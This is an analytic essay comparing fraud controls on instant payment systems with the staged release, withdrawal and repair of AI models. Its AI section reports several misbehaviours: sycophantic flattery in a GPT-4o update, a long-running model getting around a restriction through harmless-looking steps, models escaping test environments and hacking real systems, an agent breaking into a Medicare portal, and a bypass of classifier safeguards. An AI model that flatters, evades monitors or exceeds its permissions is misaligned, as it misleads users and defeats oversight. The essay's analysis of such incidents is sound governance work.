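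In the UK, a lack of legal powers delayed protection longer than missing data did. The PIE task force lists Brazil and the UK among the few places where the law lets firms pause a payment they suspect. Brazilian firms could do this from the day Pix launched, while British firms had to wait until October 2024. Firms with this power still risk their reputation each time they pause an honest customer's payment.

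The last influence on how quickly regulators respond is who bears the losses. In 2024 customers in the European Economic Area bore about 85% of fraud losses on bank transfers but only 38% on cards. Over the same period, the share of transfer fraud in which criminals manipulated the payer rose from 65% to 74% by value. Firms that don't pay for a type of fraud have less reason to count it, and regulators then lack the numbers to justify a rule. This explanation fits the UK in 2016 well but Brazil poorly, because customers there also bore most scam losses and the central bank still acted within a year. Who pays probably matters most where the regulator depends on firms for evidence or consent.

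### Did better-protected launches have less fraud?

Pix launched with payee names shown to payers, fraud notices in a shared directory and a duty to reject suspicious payments, none of which Faster Payments had at its start. If early protection makes a large difference, Pix should have a much lower fraud rate.

| Payments | Fraud counted | Payments counted | Lost per million sent |
|---|---|---|---|
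| Faster Payments, April to December 2023 | Authorised scams that victims reported within six months | Apparently part of the network's traffic | £181 |
| Faster Payments, October 2024 to September 2025 | The same | The same | £116 |
| Pix, 2024 | Fraud losses that the central bank recorded | All Pix payments | R$187 |
| Bank transfers in the European Economic Area, 2024 | All reported fraud, authorised or not | All transfers, including large company payments | About €10 |

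The Pix rate isn't directly comparable with the British rate before the refund rule, though the two are almost the same. The British figure of £116 is based on losses of about £312 million a year, which implies payments of roughly £2.7 trillion. Faster Payments carried £4.2 trillion in 2024, so Frontier Economics seems to have left out some traffic, perhaps payments by larger companies. Dividing the same losses by the full £4.2 trillion lowers the British rate to about £74, which makes Pix look worse than the British system. But the British figures also leave out unauthorised fraud, such as theft through a stolen phone, and including it would raise them.

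The European figure is low mainly because companies send very large transfers, such as payments of millions to suppliers, which raise the total without adding many scams. The difference therefore doesn't mean that a German customer is nineteen times safer than a Brazilian one.

Comparing fraud by number of payments instead of by value doesn't settle whether Pix is safer than Faster Payments. *State of the Industry Report* (2025), by the payments consultancy CMSPI, gives 417,459 scam cases among 4.5 billion Faster Payments in 2023, or 93 per million. It puts Pix fraud at 0.007% of payments, or 70 per million. But PagBrasil's *Fraudes pix vs cartão de crédito* cites a June 2024 figure from Abecs, which represents Brazil's card industry, of 12 frauds per 100,000 Pix payments, or 120 per million. Depending on the source, Pix's rate is therefore either a quarter lower than that of Faster Payments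 or more than a quarter higher. The Abecs figure deserves some suspicion because cards compete with Pix, though a central bank defending its own system also has an interest.

Unreported fraud could be larger than all these differences. In a survey by the pollster Datafolha and the Brazilian Forum on Public Security, losses to Pix scams and fake payment slips came to R$25.5 billion over twelve months, five times the official Pix figure, according to O Popular. The survey probably overstates Pix losses because it includes payment slips and depends on people's memories, while the official figure excludes losses that victims never reported.

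India and Australia are no easier to compare, because their main totals mix UPI or the NPP with cards and other methods, as Singapore's does. PayNow showed payers the recipient's name from its first day, yet Singapore lost S$913 million to scams in 2025, or roughly S$150 for each of its six million or so people. British losses to authorised scams came to about £8 per person. Singapore's count is broader and its residents are richer on average, but showing the recipient's name did not keep scams rare there.

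Comparing firms on the same network is a better test. Every firm on Faster Payments started with the same network design, yet before the refund rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to their incoming payments. No plausible gap between Pix and Faster Payments is nearly that large. How firms behave and which customers they attract seem to matter more than the protections the network had at launch.

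Early protection helped against the fraud it was designed to prevent. India required two-factor authentication from the start, and its central bank now calls account takeovers negligible. In Europe, the fraud rate on card payments was about seventeen times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not apply, than on domestic payments. Foreign payments are riskier for other reasons too, but such a large gap suggests that strong authentication reduces fraud.

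### Does fraud simply follow popularity?

In July 2024 Roberto Campos Neto, then president of Brazil's central bank, denied that Pix had become less safe and said fraud had risen because people were doing so many more things with it, according to Correio Braziliense's *Campos Neto defende segurança do Pix* (2024).

Fraud losses rose by 70% in 2024, from R$2.9 billion to R$4.9 billion, while the value of Pix payments rose by 54%. If losses had only kept pace with payments, they would have reached about R$4.5 billion, so growth in payments accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

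The rest comes from a small rise in the loss rate. IT Section, a Brazilian trade site, reports losses of R$1.7 billion in 2022. It miscalculates this as more than 1.5% of the value of Pix payments, when the share is about 0.016%. On these figures, losses per R$1 million sent rose from R$156 in 2022 to R$170 in 2023 and R$187 in 2024. The 2022 figure comes from a weak source, but the pattern is plausible because the central bank added few controls between the end of 2021 and November 2024.

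The European evidence is mixed. Over the three years to 2024, the number of euro instant payments rose by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so the share of payments that were fraudulent grew by almost 40%. The value of payments rose by 74% and the value of fraud by 59%, so fraud per euro sent fell by about 9%, because the average fraudulent payment became much smaller. These figures leave out eight EU countries, and people in different countries use instant payments for different things.

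The clearest support for the popularity explanation comes from RTP, a private US instant payment system that few consumers have heard of. RTP reported 123 fraud cases among 35 million payments in April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Only 2% of Firms Report Fraud on Real-Time Rails*. That is 3.5 per million, about a twentieth of even the lower Pix figure, though banks may not report every case. Brazilians make more Pix payments in a single day than RTP carried that month, so a criminal looking for victims would naturally start with Pix.

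A payment system's popularity attracts scammers, but it doesn't determine how much they steal. In the first year of the UK's refund rule, people sent more money over Faster Payments and lost less of it to scams.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a general version of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are obvious, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, a government could easily have changed the design of the car in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

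The first half of the dilemma fits payments poorly. People in the industry warned about fraud more than a year before Faster Payments opened, and Brazil's central bank discussed it in the consultation before Pix. Scammers were already calling people and pretending to be from their bank, and instant payments gave them a faster way to collect the money. Nobody knew how large the problem would become, and in the UK its size stayed unknown because banks didn't keep proper counts.

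*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, helps explain this. Its central claim is that the dilemma is milder when a technology is new but the way it causes harm is familiar, as with air pollution from a new kind of factory, where chemists already understand the pollutants. Regulation still arrives late in such cases, but it tends to catch up. The article also lists conditions that make control harder, including risks that depend heavily on how people behave. Both points partly apply to payments, because the scams are familiar but criminals change their methods whenever a firm changes its checks.

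The second half, that a system is harder to change once it is widely used, fits better. In December 2025, 148 million people and 12 million companies used Pix, so Brazil's central bank could not switch it off for a month to redesign it. India's proposed one-hour wait, which the Reserve Bank has reportedly dropped, would have been much easier to introduce in 2016, before banks had built their systems around instant payment and customers had grown used to it.

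Controls could still be added years after launch. NPCI ended collect requests between individuals nine years after UPI opened, and the EU made banks across the euro area add a name check almost eight years after instant euro payments began. Neither change altered the basic service. Refund rules were harder to introduce, partly because they moved large losses onto firms that had not paid them before.

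Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct, keeping several options open, and building systems that tolerate mistakes. By this standard, Pix's most valuable feature at launch may have been its central directory. It showed payers the recipient's name, which stopped only some scams, but the central bank could later use it to record types of fraud, block flagged keys and trace stolen money. Faster Payments had no such directory, so the British had to build the name check separately and connect firms to it in stages. This suggests that early design did more to help Brazil repair Pix than to keep fraud down.

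### Fast and faulty, or slow and tested?

Adaptive regulation means writing a rule with the expectation of changing it as evidence arrives. Genus and Stirling, writing on responsible innovation, describe a related idea called responsiveness, the ability to change direction as people learn. This is a reason to act early, provided somebody checks the results and corrects mistakes.

Early protection helped in Brazil, where MED returned about R$650 million between January and November 2025 even without tracing. If the central bank had waited until it could trace the whole chain of transfers, victims would have had no common procedure for recovering that money.

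The central bank was much slower to correct its rules. It took almost five years to give people more time to contest a wrongful MED return. Jornal de Brasília's *Banco Central amplia prazo para contestar devolução fraudulenta no Pix* (2026) reported that change in September 2026. The central bank's rule on holding suspicious payments still had no objective test after almost four years.

The UK took longer, and several years under the voluntary code exposed gaps that the final rule was meant to close. But nobody tested the rule before it covered the whole market. A staggered start would have given evaluators a comparison group, though criminals would probably have moved to firms that weren't yet covered.

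Frontier Economics estimates that consumers gained £73 million a year from the rules, with £39 million in higher refunds and £34 million in avoided losses that banks would not have refunded before. At that rate, the wait of roughly ten months between the final rules and their start also cost consumers about £60 million. This is an upper estimate, because it credits the rules with the whole fall in fraud, and some firms improved their controls during those months.

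Brazil was more careful in introducing tracing, which it phased in from November 2025. Banco Central do Brasil scheduled further tests with firms for 13 April 2026, four weeks before the last stage. The phasing and tests could reveal technical faults before every victim depended on the system, but not whether victims would recover more money.

Whether acting quickly is worth the risk depends on who suffers from a mistake and how easily they can undo it. A night limit that is too low annoys customers, but they can ask their bank to raise it, so Brazil could reasonably introduce the limit without much testing. A mistaken fraud flag can shut an honest person out of Pix at their own bank, and that same bank largely decides whether to remove the flag. Brazil therefore needed a proper appeals process before it made fraud flags binding in November 2024.

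## How are AI systems released in stages and repaired afterwards?

Most people use AI models over the internet, and the models run on computers that the developer controls. A developer can therefore widen access gradually, correct a model for everyone at once, or switch it off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did all three between April and July 2026. Staged release dates back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four steps, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November.

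### Nine weeks from a few partners to the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company wanted to give the industry time to prepare, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Only partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it. The programme grew from a small group to several hundred organisations, most of which run infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

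The restriction gave partners time to repair their software before criminals had a similar tool, and gave Anthropic time to build safeguards. But Anthropic could learn little about misuse from the restricted release, because vetted security teams have little reason to misuse the model. It relied instead on people it had asked to attack the safeguards.

It released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check each conversation:

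1. A user sends Fable 5 a request.
2. The classifiers look for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival one.
3. If they flag the request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice.
4. Otherwise Fable 5 answers.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests, and expected them to act in fewer than 5% of sessions. Biologists were affected more, because the classifiers sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model. Vetted users could get a version with fewer restrictions.

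| Who got access | Model | From | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Restricted to vetted organisations |
| The public | Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | All classifiers on |
| Project Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Hacking safeguards lifted |
| Selected biology researchers | The same underlying model | Planned for the following weeks | Biology and chemistry safeguards lifted, hacking safeguards on |

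Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. That is a decent result, but the public would soon spend far more time trying. If 10,000 of 100 million users each tried for an hour, they would spend 10,000 hours in total, though most would be less skilled than the testers.

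Some stages were introduced for reasons other than safety. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June because it was unsure it had enough computers to meet demand.

### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The Commerce Department used its power over exports to impose the ban, which also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

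| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government issues its order, and all users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws in its tests, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

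Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion and ran the comparison itself. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Their view is better evidence, though the public learned of it through Anthropic.

The company argued that one narrow bypass should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that this standard would stop nearly every new model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The letter conveying the order gave no details of the government's concern.

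The government had some reason for caution. After three days of public use, nobody knew whether the bypass was an isolated gap or the first of many, and Anthropic could restore the service later if the fear proved wrong. The government's method is harder to defend, because a company can't fix a fault that the order doesn't describe, and a rule about nationality had little to do with whether the safeguards worked.

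Anthropic's repair was a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that is too vague to help an attacker. That qualification matters because attackers can easily retry, and somebody who made 200 attempts might get through once or twice. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the repair inconvenienced honest customers too.

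The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on what it adds, since other models could already do the same. With a shared scale, both sides could have discussed the severity of the bypass on 12 June, not just its existence.

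### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing several delays, which some news reports merged into one. They affect different stages of a model's life:

- **Release.** Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It tied the pause to that improvement, with no date attached.
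- **Training.** It put off pretraining, the long first phase of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to make its behaviour more reliable.
- **Research.** As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

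The company also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Adding this stage before customers get access is sensible because even an unreleased model can harm people outside the company. During the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped their developers' test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal.

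Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company also let outside evaluators, including the testing group METR, work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

It is debatable how much the delays hurt Anthropic. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not treat the announcement as a serious loss. Critics were unconvinced by the company's record, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

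The delays are also voluntary, so the company that imposed them can end them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the speed of development. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying now.

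### Models that nobody can switch off

Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it promotes as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

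A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order three days later could have stopped the company from distributing more copies, but people would have kept those they had already downloaded.

Anthropic's repair would not have worked on a downloadable model either. Its classifiers are separate systems that run alongside the model, and somebody running a downloaded copy can leave them out. A developer can publish a corrected version, but users have to replace the old one themselves, and a user who wants to misuse the model won't.

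Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model with selected partners, offer it through its own website, or publish a smaller version and wait. These steps matter more for open-weight models than for models the developer hosts, because the developer cannot apply what it learns later to copies already in circulation.

Openness lets companies adapt an AI model, keep their data on their own computers, and rely on continued access to the model, which Fable 5's users could not do in June. Ergo is also less capable than the best closed models, and a weaker model generally gives criminals less help. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

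That gap does not make withdrawal effective, however. One of the models that matched Fable 5's performance in Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Switching off Fable 5 could not remove an ability that people could get from a model nobody controls. Even within the United States, a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, according to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026).

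### A faulty update that OpenAI reversed in five days

Developers also change models that people already use, and an update can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and its replies became sycophantic. They flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the timing:

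| April 2025 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Begins sending out the update |
| Friday 25 | Finishes the rollout |
| Sunday 27 | Late at night, changes the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | Starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The staged rollout did not catch the problem. OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the update to a small share of users to compare their reactions with those of people on the old version. Both the tests and the comparison gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the new version. It later said that going ahead was the wrong decision.

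The trial used the wrong measure. It tested whether users preferred the replies, and because people tend to like flattery, such a test will favour a model that flatters them. A larger or longer trial with the same measure would probably have given the same result. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to testers' impressions, and add an optional early stage in which users could give feedback.

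OpenAI reversed the change quickly partly because users noticed the fault and posted examples within days, and partly because it still had the previous version. Nobody was counting the people who had made a bad decision on the model's encouragement, so OpenAI could not tell how many there were, and restoring the old model did not help them.

### Waymo, where someone counts the crashes

Driverless cars are a rare case in which the harm from an AI system is easy to define and count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, tracks its cars' mileage and crashes, so it can compare them with human drivers. It found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

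Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which drivers count as comparable. But that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and outsiders can check the crash counts because US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

A low average injury rate can hide a specific fault. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so an injury rate would not have shown the problem even if the figures had run past June.

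Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. This remedy was more precise than the June order against Anthropic because it removed only the function that had failed. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

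The evidence supports keeping the cars on city streets and, until Waymo fixes the fault, off freeways. The city service probably prevents injuries if passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers. Suspending freeway trips sacrifices little and avoids a kind of crash that might be severe. OpenAI and Anthropic could not make this calculation for a chatbot, because they have no comparable count of the harm either with or without it.

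### What the US government sees before release

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. In a staged release like that of Mythos, the government would therefore get access before the first partners.

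The order concentrates on hacking, so an update like the one that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users would fall outside it. Its section on frontier models creates no duty to report problems after release, and the order bars using that section to create compulsory licences. Ten days after the order, before the framework existed, the government took Fable 5 offline under its separate export powers.

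Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published it by 13 October, and that it was unclear which models it covered or who could see it. Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Classifying the tests is reasonable, since publishing them could help attackers. Secrecy about which models qualify and what developers must do is much harder to justify, and makes it difficult for outsiders to learn whether early access prevents harm.

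Six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and to let it test new safeguards independently. These arrangements could give regulators better information than a leaked or forwarded report, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no set penalty.

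### What companies must report after release

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

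| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone its high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Europe will therefore have a working reporting system for the largest models well before it has one for many systems that make decisions about individuals.

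A case in Australia shows why deadlines matter. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

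Those two dates don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI understood what its agent had done and how much came after. A deadline that starts when the developer finds out would shorten only the later part. To shorten the earlier part, either the developer has to watch its agents closely enough to notice a break-in, or the portal's owner has to notice it.

Even so, the European rule might not have helped Australia. It requires a report to European authorities, and a breach in Australia may not trigger it. A health department whose records an agent has accessed needs to hear directly and immediately, so that it can close the security gap, check what the agent saw and warn the people affected.

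## Which lessons from payments apply to AI?

Regulators could add protection to payment systems years after launch because those systems had five useful features:

- Payments pass through a central point. That is where Brazil's central bank enforced its R$15,000 cap after the 2025 thefts.
- The harm is mostly money, so a regulator can count it and a firm can refund it.
- One event causes a limited loss. Nearly all British scams fell below the refund cap.
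- Every account belongs to a firm that a regulator can find and bill.
- A regulator has power over those firms. British refunds had to wait until Parliament supplied it.

These conditions are inferred from the history of instant payment systems, and nobody has tested them on AI. How many of them an AI system meets depends largely on where the model runs and what it can do.

| Condition | Models served online | AI agents acting for users | Open-weight models |
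|---|---|---|---|
| Central point | Yes, but a separate one at each developer | Partly; the developer, the bank and each website see different steps | No |
| Harm counted in money | Seldom | Often for purchases, seldom for break-ins or leaked files | Seldom, and nobody records the use |
| Limited loss per event | Usually, but not for help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Only if somebody limits what the agent can reach | Usually, but nobody can enforce a limit |
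| Identifiable firms | Yes | Yes, but several may share the blame | The publisher, but often not the person running a copy |
| Regulator with power | Partly; the EU can fine developers, and the US has used export controls | Partly; financial regulators cover the payment, not the whole agent | Mainly over the publisher, before release |

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check every request, much as a central bank can check payments. But each developer does this differently. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways of controlling AI in use and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products. Anthropic filters its models' output on its own servers, while OpenAI offers business customers a free filtering service that they have to call separately. A law that required "output filtering" without defining it would mean different things at the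 two companies.

AI agents that spend money are the closest match to the payment case, because their payments still go through a bank. Open-weight models are the furthest from it. When someone runs one on a laptop, there is no shared point for monitoring its use, as Ansari notes. The user can also remove the built-in safeguards through further training, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

### Who has compared payments with AI before?

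Ansari has already compared the governance of AI in use with three existing systems, and considers the monitoring of payments for money laundering the closest analogy, ahead of side-effect reporting for medicines and safety reporting in aviation. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and the companies that host AI models could do something similar. The banking regime took thirty years to develop and depends on cooperation across more than 200 jurisdictions.

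Faulkner (2026), in *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, calls AI agents the next version of the problem banks had with Zelle, and wants rules on who pays for losses in place before those losses grow. Faulkner runs Darwinium, a company that sells fraud controls, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Zeltser, a security specialist, describes four rounds in which regulation and liability pushed banks to protect customers' devices, and expects agents to start a fifth. Outside payments, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows the capital buffers and stress tests that regulators imposed on banks after the 2008 crisis.

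None of these works appears to compare the dates and results of fraud controls on instant payment systems with the staged release of AI models. The pairings below are therefore also inferences, and weaker evidence than a trial of the AI controls would be.

### Limits and holds

NPCI limits new UPI users to ₹5,000 in their first 24 hours. An AI developer can similarly give new accounts fewer functions, or reserve the risky ones for people it has vetted, as Anthropic did with hacking and biology. A payment cap limits the loss, but a cap of fifty messages a day doesn't stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer. The developer therefore has to judge which requests are dangerous, which is much harder than checking a payment against a limit.

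Limits work better on AI agents. Suppose Helen lets an AI assistant pay her household bills, up to £200 each and only to companies she has paid before. A criminal who hijacked the assistant could do little with it. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists ten principles for managing agents. The first is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

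Permissions are harder to add up than money, though. Zeltser cites Willison's warning about agents that can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. Each ability is ordinary in an assistant, but together they may let a stranger use an email to make the agent send Helen's files away.

The counterpart of holding a suspicious payment is stopping an agent until a person approves its next action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a weakness in this approach. OpenAI was internally using a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it sometimes got around a restriction through several steps that each looked acceptable. Fraudsters in Britain similarly had victims split one large payment into smaller ones. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session and ask the user to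 look.

Users may not check an agent's requests carefully. If an agent takes 400 actions overnight and asks about one in ten, its owner wakes up to 40 requests and will probably approve some unread. Some US banks used to show customers a familiar picture at login, so that a missing picture would reveal a fake site. Zeltser, who prefers controls at the provider's end, reports that user studies found people ignored the missing picture.

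German banks offer a better example in chipTAN, which has customers confirm the recipient and amount on a separate device before the bank accepts a payment. The equivalent for agents would be a confirmation that the agent can't see or forge. It would protect Helen from a hijacked assistant, but not from a caller who persuaded her to confirm.

### Fraud flags and incident reports

Pix's directory attaches a fraud flag to a person's tax number, so other banks can recognise someone whom one bank has caught. An AI incident report describes how a model behaved, which helps other developers decide what to test for, but not whom to refuse. Sharing records about particular agents would require something like a tax number for each agent, and "traceable identity" is another of Singapore's principles. Banks are some way from being able to identify agents like this. Faulkner says Darwinium's clients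 can't reliably tell a customer from an AI agent acting for that customer.

Reports of AI failures are also harder to collect than reports of payment fraud. Fraud victims usually notice eventually that their money is gone, and complain. People may never learn that a chatbot misled them or that an agent read their records, so the public depends more on AI companies to report their own failures.

Ansari suggests borrowing from aviation, where reporting is separate from liability and the investigators are independent of both the airlines and the regulator. This is in tension with the British experience, where the prospect of paying refunds made banks look harder for mule accounts. A law could combine the two approaches by penalising late reports heavily and leaving compensation to a separate process, so a company would gain nothing by waiting to report.

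Good records also help outsiders. Brazil's central bank publishes monthly figures on Pix payments and refund claims, and researchers used them to build *PixSim* (2026), an open simulator of fraud and recovery.

### Who would pay for an agent's mistake?

Suppose Helen's AI assistant has no spending limit, accepts a fake invoice, and sends £5,000 to a mule account. British law might still treat the payment as authorised, even though Helen made no decision about it at the time. The refund rule relies on ideas of deception and carelessness that fit people better than AI, and Coyle (2026) warns in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that neither payment law nor product law may cover such losses. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026, extend strict liability to AI systems, so victims need not prove fault. But the rules exclude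 purely financial losses like Helen's.

Even if the British refund rule covered her, each bank would owe £2,500 and the company that built the assistant would owe nothing. Receiving banks were in much the same position until the rule gave them a reason to act.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, and that when several companies can reduce it, they should share the cost, because any company that pays nothing will tend to do too little. It also reports that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided liability for AI agents.

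*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making the agent's provider liable for actions beyond what the user allowed, the website or platform liable for careless login security, and the user liable for knowingly overriding required warnings. In a Darwinium survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, no majority agreed on who is responsible for an agent's bad transaction: 39% said the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank.

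American courts may be the first to decide who pays for an AI agent's mistakes. Ryan Calo, a law professor, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, so victims would have to prove negligence. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, expects something close to strict liability for companies that use agents in their business. If both are right, a bank or shop will usually pay for an agent's mistake, while the developer, which is best placed to correct the model, usually won't.

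Splitting the cost of a harm also requires a set amount to divide. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Google's AI search summary falsely described a Canadian musician as a sex offender, and no formula like the British one sets the compensation for that. Schneier calculates that if a tenth of the summaries contain mistakes, Google produces about 16,000 faulty summaries a second. Liability might force the company to make such errors very rare, which Schneier would welcome, but it might also make many uses of agents unprofitable. Small payment firms had a similar fear about British refunds.

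### Suspending a firm and withdrawing a model

When Brazil's central bank removes a firm from Pix, the firm's customers can open an account elsewhere. Withdrawing a hosted model affects every user at once, as happened with Fable 5. So when a fault is limited to one function, it is usually better to remove only that function, as with Waymo's freeway trips.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open release, treats this as an added drawback and weighs it against benefits such as privacy, competition and local control. That seems right, because being unable to withdraw a model makes a mistaken release more harmful, but some open releases can still be worthwhile.

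### Why release early and repair?

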